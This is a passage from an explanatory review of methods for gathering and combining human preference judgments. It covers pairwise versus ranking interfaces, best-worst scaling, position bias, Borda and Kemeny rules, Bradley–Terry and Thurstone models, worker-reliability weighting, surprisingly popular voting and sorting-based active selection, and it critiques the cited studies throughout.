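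Kuhlman asked the workers whether the finished ranking reflected their preferences, and their answers did not differ significantly between the layouts. This is surprising, because four or five pairs are far too few to rank a large set of colleges. She cites a theoretical result that the number of randomly chosen pairs must grow in proportion to the number of items, so 100 colleges would need roughly 100 pairs. The workers may have found a long table of colleges hard to judge, or they may have been generous because a bonus depended on producing a satisfactory ranking. Either way, people's approval of a ranking is weak evidence that the interface captured their preferences. Bins got people to sort more items, but the experiment did not measure whether the resulting rankings were more accurate.

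### Six interfaces, two tasks

Ou and colleagues made the broadest comparison, in a paper written in 2022 and posted in October 2026. In it, 180 people judged summaries of news articles and another 180 adjusted the colours of photographs. Each person worked through three articles or three photographs using one of the six interfaces, and each interface had 30 users per task.

The researchers collected data from 635 people and excluded 275, for reasons such as giving inconsistent personal details or spending three seconds or less on a round of summaries. Such rules remove careless answers, but if they excluded more people from some interfaces than from others, the remaining groups may not be strictly comparable.

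The table below gives the results for news summaries. Ou and colleagues report most of them as statistical model coefficients, converted here into seconds and counts for a typical participant. The models do not cover the single slider. Judging by the times, each list screen held four summaries.

| Interface | Seconds per screen | Seconds per item | Rounds per article | Ties per article | "I don't know" per article | Satisfaction (0–100) |
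|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 40 | 19 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Slider list | 70 | 18 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 56 |
| Strict ranking | 70 | 18 | 6.8 | not allowed | 1.1 | 58 |
| Ranking with ties | 70 | 17 | 7.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 59 |
| Labelled ranking | 70 | 18 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 65 |

**Time.** People spent about 18 seconds per summary in every format, which suggests that reading took up most of the time. With photographs, a pair took about 7 seconds (3.4 per photograph) and a ranked list about 22 (5.5 per photograph). Ou and colleagues write that pairs were not significantly faster per item, but their table shows a clear difference for photographs (*p* < .001, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large). Arranging a list takes up a larger share of the time when people can take in each item at a glance.

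If a pair counts as one bit of information and a strict ranking of four items as 4.6, these times mean that ranking took about 60% less time per bit than comparing pairs for summaries and 33% less for photographs. The Finnish figure for four proposals, 48%, falls between the two. Lists seem to save the most time when items take long to read.

In both tasks, people using the single slider needed significantly more rounds than those using pairs or the slider list. For summaries, the other formats all took about seven rounds, so lists did not get people to a satisfactory summary in fewer rounds, even though each round gave the optimiser more information. Multiplying rounds by time per round gives roughly five minutes per article with pairs and eight with lists. For photographs, people took about nine or ten rounds with pairs and eight with the ranking that allowed ties, but they finished in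 about one minute with pairs and three with the ranking.

One reason may be that the optimiser had few rounds to use the extra information. It started choosing options only in the fifth round, so in a typical run with summaries it chose them for about three rounds. A longer task might have favoured lists more.

**Ties.** People tied a larger share of their judgments when they compared pairs of summaries than when they ranked lists of them. Ou and colleagues conclude that lists help people express indifference, because people recorded more ties with them, but a list of four items contains six pairs and so offers six times as many chances to record a tie as a single pair. Over seven rounds, a person comparing pairs made seven judgments and tied about 1.8 of them, or a quarter. A person ranking lists of four made the equivalent of 43 judgments and tied about three, or 7%. With photographs, ties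 were rare in both formats.

The labelled ranking produced more ties than the other lists, at about 17% of pairs in both tasks. Two summaries that both seem "good" end up in the same slot. People may have had no real preference between the tied summaries, or the scale may have had too few labels to show one.

People who had no option to tie summaries in a ranking chose "I don't know" about six times as often as those who did, probably for summaries they would otherwise have tied. A designer who offers only one of these options therefore cannot assume that people will use it only for what its name says.

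**Satisfaction.** The paper's text and its statistical table give opposite results for summaries. In the text, people who ranked summaries with ties gave an average satisfaction score of 73.7, against 63.8 for people who compared pairs. In the table, the figures are 59 for the ranking and 69 for the pairs. The paper's claim that people were more satisfied with lists than with pairs relies on the figures in the text. For photographs, the table does put the ranking with ties ahead of pairs, at 64 against 58 (*p* = .029). The safest reading is that neither format is reliably more satisfying.

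Ou and colleagues recommend the labelled ranking, mainly because it led to higher "learned utility", the optimiser's estimate of how much the person likes the options it is offering.

For photographs, the table supports them. The other two rankings scored about 0.06 lower than the labelled ranking, and pairs scored 0.17 lower. But the differences between the three rankings are modest (*p* = .032 and .028) and would not be significant after a standard correction for the number of tests in the paper.

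For summaries, the text again claims that the labelled ranking did significantly better than pairs and both other rankings, but the table does not support this. The differences from the strict ranking (*p* = .780) and from the ranking with ties (*p* = .390) could easily be due to chance. The difference from pairs is significant, but it favours pairs by 0.229, the reverse of the result for photographs. The paper also lists length among the labelled ranking's successes. Shorter summaries were better, but in the table those from the labelled ranking were slightly longer than those from pairs and from the strict ranking.

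The comparison with pairs would be hard to interpret even if the text and tables agreed, because the interfaces used different optimisers. The two slider interfaces used one that learns from scores, the pair interface used one that learns from choices, and the three rankings used an extended version of the second. All of them did better than random search in simulations by Ou and colleagues, but one could still be better than another, or produce higher estimates for the same degree of liking. Only the three rankings allow a like-for-like comparison. The optimiser also discarded ties and "I don't know" answers, so the extra ties in the labelled ranking, which Ou and colleagues count among its merits, did not affect what people saw next.

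The study gives good reason to avoid the single slider when people judge one item after another, and it supports the paper's advice to use pairs when speed matters. The evidence that labelled rankings beat ordinary ones is weak, but they take no extra time, so a designer who wants a rough idea of the gaps between items loses little by using them.

### Picking only the best and the worst

*Best-worst scaling* avoids much of the work of ordering a full list. A person sees a small set of items and picks only the best and the worst. If someone sees four summaries, A to D, and picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. The two picks therefore give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

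Picking the best and worst of *n* items gives the order of 2*n* − 3 pairs, which is 7 of 10 for a set of five but only 17 of 45 for a set of ten. Researchers therefore keep the sets small and show each item in several of them. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, which applies the method to judgments of faces, gives designs in which 50 items need 50 screens, whereas comparing every pair would take 1,225.

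The main claim for best-worst scaling is that people give the same answers when asked again. In the study of faces, it produced nearly the same group averages as ordinary ratings, but more consistent scores for individual people. The gain therefore matters most when a researcher needs each person's own ranking, since much of the inconsistency averages out in a large crowd.

In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) compared best–worst scaling with full rankings. They used ten life values, such as benevolence, security and power, because people's values rarely change within minutes. In one experiment, 101 people dragged all ten into order, twice. In another, 100 people did the best–worst task twice. The task had 11 screens of five or six values, arranged so that each value appeared six times and each pair of values appeared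 together three times. A value's score was the number of times a person picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, all divided by six.

The average Kendall's tau between people's first and second attempts was 0.47 for ranking and 0.69 for best-worst scaling. Rankings changed most in the middle. On the second attempt, 81% of people put a different value in sixth place, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last place. People seem to know what they care about most and least, but to be much less sure about the rest.

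Some of the difference arises because the best-worst task collected more data. It took 8.6 minutes, against 4.6 for ranking, and its 11 screens yielded 87 pairwise comparisons per attempt, while one ranking of ten items contains 45. If people had ranked the values twice on each occasion and averaged the results, random errors would have partly cancelled out. A standard formula for the effect of lengthening a test suggests that tau would then have risen from 0.47 to about 0.6. By that rough estimate, the extra time accounts for around half of the best-worst task's advantage.

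Ties also account for some of it. On average, the ten values received only about seven different best-worst scores, so several were tied. When someone gives two values the same score both times, the version of tau used here leaves that pair out. In the ranking task, the same person had to put one above the other and might reverse them the next time, which counts as a disagreement. This advantage is fair if the researcher accepts ties, but it disappears if the project needs a strict order.

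Liang and colleagues also varied the wording. Some people saw names such as "benevolence", others saw descriptions such as "helpful, honest, forgiving", and some switched from one to the other between attempts. When the wording stayed the same, tau was 0.55 for ranking and 0.82 for best-worst scaling. When it changed, tau fell to 0.31 and 0.41. In a third experiment, 148 people did both tasks, and the two formats agreed well when the wording was the same (tau = 0.75). Changing the wording altered people's answers more than changing the format did. In a survey, the wording of the items probably deserves at least as much testing as the choice between ranking and best-worst scaling.

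The method suits long lists of short items better than long texts. Each value in this experiment appeared on six screens. Rereading a two-word value takes almost no time, but rereading a news summary that often would cancel much of the time saved. People may also use different criteria to pick the best and worst items. For example, someone may choose one summary because it is lively and reject another because it contains an error. Subtracting worst picks from best picks would then combine two somewhat different measures.

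### Where items start on the screen

Every format has to show some item first, and Kuhlman points out that the order can bias people's choices, as researchers have observed with web search results. The college task therefore began with the names shuffled in a grid instead of a list, so that no college looked like the front runner.

The starting order can have a large effect on a crowd's ranking even if only a minority is undecided. Suppose 100 people are asked to drag summaries A and B into order. Of these, 36 prefer B, 34 prefer A, and 30 have no preference and leave the order as it is. If A always starts on top, A wins by 64 to 36. If A starts on top for half of each group and B for the other half, B wins by 51 to 49 with the same preferences.

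Shuffling the starting order removes the bias from the total, but not from each person's answer. The 30 undecided people still submit a strict order that doesn't reflect a preference, and shuffling only makes their answers cancel out. That is enough for ranking items by the votes of a large crowd, but it doesn't help a system that learns one person's taste, because there are no other people's answers to offset the arbitrary ones. Allowing ties means undecided people don't have to make up an order, provided they use the option.

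Pairs have the same problem with left and right. A program can swap the sides at random, or show a few pairs twice with the sides reversed. The designer can use the repeated pairs to detect someone who always clicks on the left, because their two answers will contradict each other. But a person who remembers the pair may repeat the earlier answer just to be consistent.

Position can also distort comparisons between formats. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the ranking task started from a shuffled list, while the best-worst task shuffled the order of its 11 screens but kept the values on each screen in a fixed order. Someone who pays no attention and always marks the top value as best and the bottom one as worst would give identical best-worst answers both times and get a perfect tau of 1. If the same person ranked the values by dragging them across from top to bottom, the two shuffled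 lists would produce unrelated rankings, and tau would average 0. A few such people would make best-worst scaling look more reliable than it is.

In the wording test, tau for the best-worst answers halved, from 0.82 to 0.41, which means most people were reading the words. A habit of clicking on certain positions would have kept the answers consistent even when the words changed. The lead over ranking also shrank, from 0.27 to 0.10. If position habits add about the same amount to the lead in both conditions, they can explain no more than about 0.10 of the original 0.27.

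## How are many people's answers combined into one ranking?

Suppose five workers rank three summaries. Three submit A, B, C and two submit B, C, A. The combined ranking could start with A, which most workers put first, or with B, which nobody put last. Both choices are reasonable, and the two best-known counting rules give different winners.

### Counting points or counting disagreements

*Borda's rule* gives points by position. In a list of three, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. B gets 7 points, because three workers put it second and two put it first. A gets 6 and C gets 2, so the combined order is B, A, C.

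*Kemeny's rule* picks the order with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is one worker ranking one pair the other way round. The order A, B, C has four disagreements, because two workers each put both B and C above A. B, A, C has five and every other order has at least six, so Kemeny's rule puts A first.

A loses under Borda's rule because the two workers who prefer B put A two places lower, with C in between. If C had not been on the list, A would have beaten B by three points to two. Adding C changes the winner even though nobody ranks C above B. Anyone who uses Borda's rule therefore has to choose the items on the list carefully, even those with no chance of winning.

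Kemeny's rule is harder to compute. Three items have six possible orders, but twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. No known method finds the best order quickly in every case, so programs use shortcuts for long lists.

Kemeny's rule also has a statistical justification, which *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* (Mao, Procaccia and Chen, 2013) traces to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Condorcet assumed that a true order exists and that every voter ranks each pair correctly with the same probability *p*, which is above one half. Each extra disagreement between a voter's ranking and a proposed true order then multiplies the probability of that ranking by (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is less than one. The order with the fewest total disagreements with the voters' rankings is therefore the most likely to be true.

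But the most likely order does not always start with the item most likely to be the best. Suppose all six orders were equally likely before the five workers answered. If *p* is 0.55, the order A, B, C is still the most likely, but B has a 44% chance of being the best summary and A only 40%, because both orders that start with B are fairly likely, while A, C, B is much less likely. If *p* is 0.7, A is the most likely to be the best. As Mao and colleagues recount, Young showed in 1988 that Borda's rule is the best way to find the top item when *p* is close enough to one half, so even when there is a true order, the better rule depends on how noisy the answers are.

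### Turning choices into scores

Counting works best when everyone ranks the same list. But crowd workers often see only a few pairs each, and one summary may be compared with much stronger summaries than another is. Statisticians correct for this with models that give each item a latent score.

In Thurstone's model, each item evokes an impression that varies around its latent score, and the person picks the item with the larger impression. In the simplest version, the impressions are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two impressions also follows a bell curve, centred on the gap between the two scores and with a standard deviation of √2. A wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

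P(A beats B) = Φ((*s*ᴬ − *s*ᴮ) / √2)

where *s*ᴬ and *s*ᴮ are the latent scores and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A researcher works backwards, as Thurstone did with the nineteen offences, from the share of votes to the gap in scores. If A beats B in 70% of votes, the gap is about 0.74.

The *Bradley–Terry model* starts from weights. Each item has a positive weight *w*, and its chance of winning is its share of the two weights:

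P(A beats B) = *w*ᴬ / (*w*ᴬ + *w*ᴮ)

The odds of A beating B are therefore *w*ᴬ to *w*ᴮ. If the latent score is the logarithm of the weight, the log-odds equal A's score minus B's. Noisy impressions lead to the same formula if the difference between two impressions has a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly fatter tails.

Both models can predict the result of a comparison that nobody has voted on. Suppose A beats B in 70% of votes and B beats C in 70%. Each result means odds of 7 to 3. Under Bradley–Terry, these odds multiply, so the odds of A beating C are 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%. In Thurstone's model, the two gaps of 0.74 add up to 1.48, which gives a probability of 85%.

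Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model differ more when votes are lopsided. If A beats B in 90% of votes and B beats C in 90%, Bradley–Terry predicts that C will beat A about once in 82 votes, while Thurstone's model predicts about once in 190. Most crowd data contain too few such upsets to show which model is right. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) uses Bradley–Terry because it is quicker to compute and earlier work had found that the two perform about equally well.

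Both predictions assume that everyone shares one set of scores and that their answers differ only by chance. If people instead have firm but different tastes, the same two 70% results are consistent with A beating C in anywhere from 40% to 100% of votes.

### Fitting the scores

Real votes rarely fit a model perfectly, so the scores have to be a compromise. The usual method is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. For any proposed scores, Bradley–Terry gives a probability for each answer. A computer adjusts the scores until the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is as large as possible:

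maximise Σ log [ *w*(winner) / (*w*(winner) + *w*(loser)) ]

The model fits the scores to all the answers together. Suppose 100 people vote on each pair. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 76 to 24, a narrower win than the model would predict from the first two results. The best-fitting scores give A a 66% chance against B, B a 66% chance against C, and A an 80% chance against C. These chances don't exactly match the votes on any pair, but each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 146 for A.

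When people compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry puts the items in order of their number of wins. Borda also counts wins, because an item in a full ranking earns one point for each item below it. So if everyone ranks the whole list, fitting Bradley–Terry to the pairs in those rankings gives the same order as Borda. Bradley–Terry also estimates the gaps between items, but its order differs from the order by wins only when some pairs have received more votes than others. In that case, a summary that wins half its votes against the strongest rivals may be better than one that wins 60% against weak ones.

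The fitting also fails if A has won every vote, because raising A's score always makes the data more probable, so the best score is infinite. The same happens when a group of items has never lost to the rest. Chen and colleagues keep all the scores finite by adding an imaginary item with one win and one loss against every real item. The researcher can choose how much weight these imaginary votes carry.

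### Rankings as a series of choices

The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an item is its weight divided by the total weight of the items left.

Suppose A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1. A has a 3/6 chance of coming first. Once A is gone, B has a 2/3 chance of coming next, and C takes the last place. The probability of the order A, B, C is therefore

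3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3

The order C, B, A has a probability of 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. The probabilities of the three orders that put A above B add up to 3/5, the same as Bradley–Terry predicts for A against B alone.

These steps are selection sort with some randomness added. Someone who starts by throwing out the worst item, or who sorts the list into good and bad first, does not follow these steps. The model can still fit that person's rankings, but it does not describe how they made them.

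The model assumes *Luce's choice axiom*, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Under this axiom, how often people choose A relative to B does not depend on what other options are available. If A has a weight of 3 and B has a weight of 2, people should pick A 1.5 times as often as B, whether or not C is also an option.

This axiom can fail when items are similar. Suppose half of a group prefers a serious summary and half a funny one, and the designer then adds a second funny summary almost identical to the first. With three equal weights, the axiom predicts a third of the votes for each, so the serious summary should drop from 50% to 33%. It seems more likely that the people who like serious summaries would keep choosing the serious one, and the two funny ones would split the other half. Crowd votes on AI systems can also violate the axiom.

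### Do models beat counting?

Mao and colleagues tested the rules on two tasks with a true order. In one, Mechanical Turk workers sorted four pictures by the number of dots. In the other, they sorted four sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them. The researchers made the dot task harder by using pictures with closer numbers of dots, and the puzzle task harder by using puzzles that all needed more moves. They collected about 3,200 rankings for each task and combined them in random groups of ten.

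In simulations, *plurality*, which counts only first places, was consistently the worst way to find the top item, and Borda's rule was among the best. In an experiment with real workers, Borda's rule was among the methods that made the most mistakes about the top item, and plurality did much better than expected. Plurality did badly at finding the full order in both the simulations and the experiment. Borda's rule, Kemeny's rule and Thurstone's model all did better, and none of the three was clearly best.

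That tie is roughly what one would expect, because every worker ranked all four items and the model had no uneven comparisons to correct. The reversal over the top item is harder to explain, and it suggests that people's errors do not follow Condorcet's or Thurstone's assumptions. Workers differed greatly in how much effort they put into the puzzles. Most compared them in their heads, but some used pencil and paper and a few wrote programs to solve them. Workers had less room to try harder with the dots, but the simulations were wrong there too.

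In *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information*, Steyvers, Lee and colleagues analysed longer lists from 78 students, who put ten items in order for each of 17 questions, such as US presidents by term of office and books by release date. Many students knew little about some topics, and only about 1% of the lists were completely right. The table shows how many of the 45 pairs of items in each list were in the wrong order, averaged over the 17 questions.

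| Source of the ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Thurstone's model, allowing for guessers | 7.29 | 0.68 |
| Condorcet's model, allowing for guessers | 7.29 | 0.68 |
| Borda's rule | 7.47 | 0.67 |
| Best single student | 7.8 | 0.65 |
| Most common list | 9.67 | 0.57 |
| Average student | 13.3 | 0.41 |
| Random order | 22.5 | 0 |

The combined rankings were far better than the average student's and slightly better than those of the best student, whom nobody could have identified without the answer key. The two models were hardly better than Borda's rule. Choosing the most common list worked poorly because no two students gave the same list on 8 of the 17 questions. It was still the only method that got any question completely right, which it did for the presidents and US holidays.

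Combining answers cannot make up for knowledge that almost nobody has. When the students ordered world cities by population, they got 19.3 pairs wrong on average, not much better than chance, and their combined ranking still had 16 wrong.

### A game that rewards agreement

*Learning Consensus Opinion* (Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin, 2009) describes *Picture This*, a game Microsoft built to learn which pictures people considered the best results for an image search, since there were no correct answers to look up.

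The game paired strangers online and showed both the same search term and images, with the images in different random orders. Each player picked the best image. If they agreed, both earned a point for every image on the screen, and the next round had one more image, up to nine. If they disagreed, they earned nothing and the next round had one fewer, down to two. A game lasted two minutes or until the pair reached 100 points, and players could exchange points for prizes such as T-shirts and computer hardware.

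Prizes give players a reason to cheat, so the game showed the images to each player in a different order. Two players who always clicked on the first image would then agree only by luck. Players could answer that no image was good, but they earned nothing for agreeing on that answer. The designers also included some search terms for which one image was obviously the best, and flagged anyone who missed it as a possible cheat.

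In 34 days, the game collected about 18 million pairwise preferences on 427 search terms. These came from about 5.2 million choices. Picking one image out of five, for example, counts as preferring it to each of the other four. Partners agreed about half the time, compared with 28% for random clicking.

Bennett and colleagues argue that players have a good reason to give their real opinion, since it is a good way to match a partner. That is true for players with ordinary tastes. But a player who prefers a photograph of the car for the search term "jaguar", and expects most people to pick the animal, earns more by picking the animal. This does little harm to a search engine that wants to please most people, but the data then partly record what people expect others to like.

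The researchers combined the players' choices into a consensus in three ways. The simplest scored each image by how often it won when it appeared. The second fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the pairs implied by the choices. The third, borrowed from a program that predicts moves in the board game Go, estimated each image's score and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updated both after every choice. The researchers tested the methods by fitting them to one group of players and predicting the choices of another.

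All three methods made only about a third as many errors as the search engine's own ranking. With all the data, win rates did nearly as well as the two models (35% of the search engine's errors, against 33%), but they fell further behind with less data. An image that happened to be compared with weak images had an inflated win rate until it had been compared with enough others.

The test covered only choices on which both partners agreed, so it measured how well the methods predicted popular opinion where it was clearest. The researchers got better results when they kept the disagreements in the data used for fitting. When two players pick different images out of eight, each still prefers their own pick to the six that neither chose.

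They also compared the Bradley–Terry ranking with professional editors' judgments on 60 of the search terms and reported a Kendall's tau of 0.67. By the usual definition, this means the two put 84% of pairs in the same order. But elsewhere the paper describes tau as the percentage of pairs in the correct order, which would make the agreement 67%.

### Workers who guess

So far, every answer has counted equally. Some workers click at random, however, and a few misread the instructions and answer backwards. Chen and colleagues extended Bradley–Terry to allow for this by giving each worker a reliability, η, which is the probability that the worker agrees with the true preference on a pair. The chance that a worker picks A over B is then

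η × P(A beats B) + (1 − η) × P(B beats A)

Suppose the scores give A an 80% chance of beating B. A perfectly reliable worker, with η = 1, picks A 80% of the time. A worker with η = 0.5 picks A half the time whatever the scores are, so their answers have no effect on the estimated scores. A worker with η = 0 picks A only 20% of the time, and the model counts each of their answers as a vote for the other option.

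Nobody knows the reliabilities beforehand, so the program estimates them together with the scores. It first fits the scores as if everyone were reliable. Next, it holds the scores fixed and finds the reliabilities that best explain each worker's answers, lowering η for workers who often contradict the current ranking. It then refits the scores with the new reliabilities and repeats the two steps until the scores and reliabilities barely change.

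The method relies on most workers being more accurate than a coin toss. If every score changes sign and every η becomes 1 − η, the formula gives the same probabilities, so the answers alone cannot show whether a large group or a small group is right. In simulations with an average reliability of 0.67, the method put 87% of pairs in the right order, compared with 80% for ordinary Bradley–Terry. When the average fell to 0.33, it got only 11% right because it had converged on the reversed ranking. Starting from each worker's score on five test questions with known answers raised this to 90%.

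The gain with real workers was small. Chen and colleagues had 624 people judge which of two texts was harder to read, and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents whose reading level experts had already graded. At its best setting, the new model put 69.8% of pairs in the right order, against 68.2% for ordinary Bradley–Terry. One reason is that most of these workers were good, and the model gave about half of them a perfect reliability score. Each worker had also made only about 20 comparisons, which is little evidence of reliability. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores did worse than either method, at 67.0%, probably because it treats a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-zero vote.

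Lee and colleagues, whose students ordered the US presidents, used a similar idea with Thurstone's model. They gave each student a separate amount of noise, so that an expert's impressions stayed close to the true positions and a novice's were scattered. The model estimated each student's expertise without using the answer key. Its estimates correlated with the students' actual accuracy at above 0.9 on many tasks and at 0.47 on the worst task, ordering materials by hardness.

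This works because people who know the answer agree with each other, while people who guess tend to make different mistakes. On a matter of taste, the same calculation would give a low rating to a careful person with unusual preferences. The calculation also fails on matters of fact when most people make the same mistake.

### When most people are wrong

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but many people believe it is Philadelphia, which is a large and famous city. A majority vote gets this wrong, and a reliability model makes the error worse by giving more weight to the people who agree with the majority.

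*Surprisingly popular* voting gets round this by also asking people to predict how others will answer. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, explain it with this example. Suppose 60% of people answer that Philadelphia is the capital, and they expect 90% of people to agree. The other 40% know that it isn't, but they also know that it is a common mistake, so they expect 60% of people to make it. The average prediction for "yes" is

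0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

Only 60% answer "yes", which is less than people predicted. "No" gets 40%, more than the predicted 22%, so the method picks "no". People who know the right answer often also know the popular wrong one, but people who hold the wrong belief rarely realise that it is in doubt.

With rankings, the original method would require people to predict the share of votes for every possible order. Four items have 24 orders, and few people would be willing to fill in 24 percentages. Hosseini and colleagues instead asked people which order, or which top item, would be the most common. They then split the answers into pairs of items and applied the method to each pair. They converted answers like "most people will put Russia first" into percentages using two fixed numbers, tuned on 15 of their 60 questions.

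In the experiment, 720 Mechanical Turk workers ordered four countries by population, four films by box-office takings or four paintings by auction price. The questions were so hard that the average worker's vote and prediction were each about as accurate as a random answer. Combining the votes with the predictions nevertheless produced significantly better rankings than either alone. When workers gave full rankings for both, this method beat all the usual voting rules, including Borda's, even though those rules used three times as many votes. The reported averages cover all 60 questions, including the 15 used for tuning, so they may slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

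Asking people for one favourite and a predicted ranking worked better than asking them for a full ranking and a predicted favourite, so extra detail helped more in the predictions than in the votes. Both methods took about the same time.

For longer lists, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan had 432 workers judge 36 countries, 36 films and 36 paintings, five at a time (*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, 2024). They built the full order in two ways, either correcting each five-item ranking with the workers' predictions of other people's answers and then merging the results, or merging all the votes first and correcting the pairs afterwards. Correcting first was significantly better, and it beat the standard voting rules by the widest margin on paintings, where few people know the prices. The researchers estimated that fewer than 20% of the workers were experts. Picking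 the best two of the five items and predicting other people's top two worked about as well as ranking all five.

The experiment made the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers used the true ranking to choose sets of five items spaced six places apart. Each set therefore covered most of the list, so an item's place within its set was already a good clue to its place among all 36. Close neighbours, such as the largest and second-largest countries, never appeared together. The other voting rules had the same advantage, so the comparison between methods is still fair, but anyone who doesn't already know the true ranking could not build such sets and should expect less accurate results.

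*SP-Rank* (2026), a data set that covers both list lengths, reports that the method improved the recovery of full rankings in all three subjects, and that it helped more with five items on the screen than with four. It attributes the difference to people giving more useful answers about larger sets. But the five-item questions came from lists of 36 and the four-item questions from lists of 50, so list length may also have contributed.

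*Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) acknowledges that researchers do not yet fully understand when the method recovers a true ranking. The proof in the 2024 study by Hosseini and colleagues requires enough experts, and the number needed rises as everyone else's answers get noisier. The method also requires a question with a factual answer that experts can know. If more people like the funny summary than anyone predicted, people have misjudged each other's taste, but that is not a reason to rank the summary higher.

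## Which comparison should be asked next?

A list of 100 items contains 4,950 pairs. At 25 seconds each, one person would need about 34 hours to compare them all once, and doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. With an unlimited budget, asking every annotator about every pair would be the best choice for almost any purpose, as *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) acknowledges before testing cheaper options.

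When every answer is reliable, most pairs don't need to be compared. Once people have put A above B and B above C, nobody has to compare A with C. Merge sort uses this shortcut to order 100 items with at most 573 questions, and no method that only compares pairs can average fewer than about 525. For *n* items, the number of questions grows as *n* log *n*, far more slowly than the number of pairs.

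Savings on this scale require *active selection*, choosing each question based on the answers so far. In *GitRanking* (2022), eight annotators looked at pairs of topics from the software site GitHub and picked the more general term. The 301 topics form 45,150 pairs, and comparing them all at 25 seconds each would have taken more than 310 hours. The researchers used a program to pick the most informative pairs and planned for a third of the total, or about 104 hours.

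### Close pairs use up the budget

People's answers are noisy, so a program may have to ask about the same pair several times. Suppose A is better than B, and each person picks A with the same probability. The table shows how many votes it takes for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

| Chance that one person picks A | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 70% | about 15 |
| 55% | about 270 |
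| 51% | about 6,800 |

Halving a pair's margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to settle it. Most pairs in a long list are far apart and take few votes to settle, but the exact order depends on neighbours, which are the closest pairs. For example, suppose 100 items follow the Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced latent scores, and the best item beats the worst 99% of the time. Each item then beats the one just below it only about 51.2% of the time. Settling one pair of neighbours would take about 5,000 direct votes, and there are 99 such pairs.

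Few projects need a ranking precise enough to separate the 57th-best summary from the 58th, so the designer first has to decide how accurate the order should be and which part of it matters most.

### Drawing pairs at random

The simplest rule is to draw pairs at random, ignoring earlier answers. The designer can then prepare all the questions in advance and send them to hundreds of workers at once.

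Random pairs are very inefficient for finding an exact order. Someone has to compare every two neighbours in the order directly, because no item lies between them through which their order could be deduced. If a program draws pairs from a list of 100 items without repeats, it has to draw about 4,900 of the 4,950 possible pairs on average before it has covered all 99 neighbouring pairs, even if every answer is correct.

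Random comparisons do much better when a rough order is enough. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, scored items with Elo, a chess rating system that raises or lowers a score after each result. They then used the scores to divide items into two classes, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. With both simulated and real data, the number of random comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew only as *n* log *n* for *n* items. Two comments well inside the toxic group can be in the wrong order without affecting the classification, so the program doesn't have to settle most of the close pairs.

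### Sorting with people as the comparator

A sorting algorithm can order items using only comparisons between pairs, and a person can make those comparisons. Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, tried this with two technicians, who each ranked 50 brain scans by how badly the patient's movement had spoiled the image. The program ran TimSort, a relative of merge sort, and paused whenever it needed a comparison that the technician had not yet made. The technicians finished after 206 and 211 comparisons, while comparing every pair would have taken 1,225.

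Sorting cut the more experienced technician's total time from 25 minutes to 11, even though each comparison took 3.2 seconds, up from 1.2 when working through all the pairs. Jang and colleagues suggest that people rush when they know they have more than a thousand questions to answer. Sorting also tends to present closer pairs, which probably take longer to judge.

The technicians agreed slightly more with each other when sorting (0.77 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, they could also answer "no difference", and TimSort leaves tied items in their starting order. If both technicians started from the same order, images they both tied would stay in that order, which would raise their agreement. The researchers removed this effect from the other methods by shuffling the images before each calculation, but did not do so for sorting.

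A single wrong answer can do more damage in a sort than in a full set of comparisons. In *Quicksort*, the program picks one item at random, has people compare every other item with it, and splits the list into those that won and those that lost. It then does the same within each group. If someone wrongly puts an excellent summary in the losing group, no later question in that run can move it to the winning group. When several workers supply the answers, they may also contradict each other. Marcus and colleagues rejected Quicksort for this reason, after finding that its results were unpredictable when items were hard to tell apart.

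*Just Sort It!* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) showed that wrong answers do limited damage to a ranking if people mostly make mistakes on close pairs, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The paper measured error by *displacement*, the total number of places by which the items in the list are off. One wrong answer adds at most twice the distance between the two items. Confusing the 40th and 42nd items adds at most four places, while confusing the 1st and 90th could add 178, but people rarely make that mistake.

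They then proved that if the latent scores are spread fairly evenly, total displacement after one Quicksort grows in proportion to the length of the list, so the average item is off by about the same number of places in a list of 10,000 as in a list of 100. No method that asks about each pair at most once can do better, apart from a constant factor. When many runs are combined, the share of items not in exactly the right place approaches zero as the list grows.

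For practical use, Maystre and Grossglauser recommend the following steps:

1. Sort the items again and again until the budget runs out, even if the last sort is incomplete.
2. Keep every answer but throw away the sorted lists.
3. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to the answers and rank the items by their scores.

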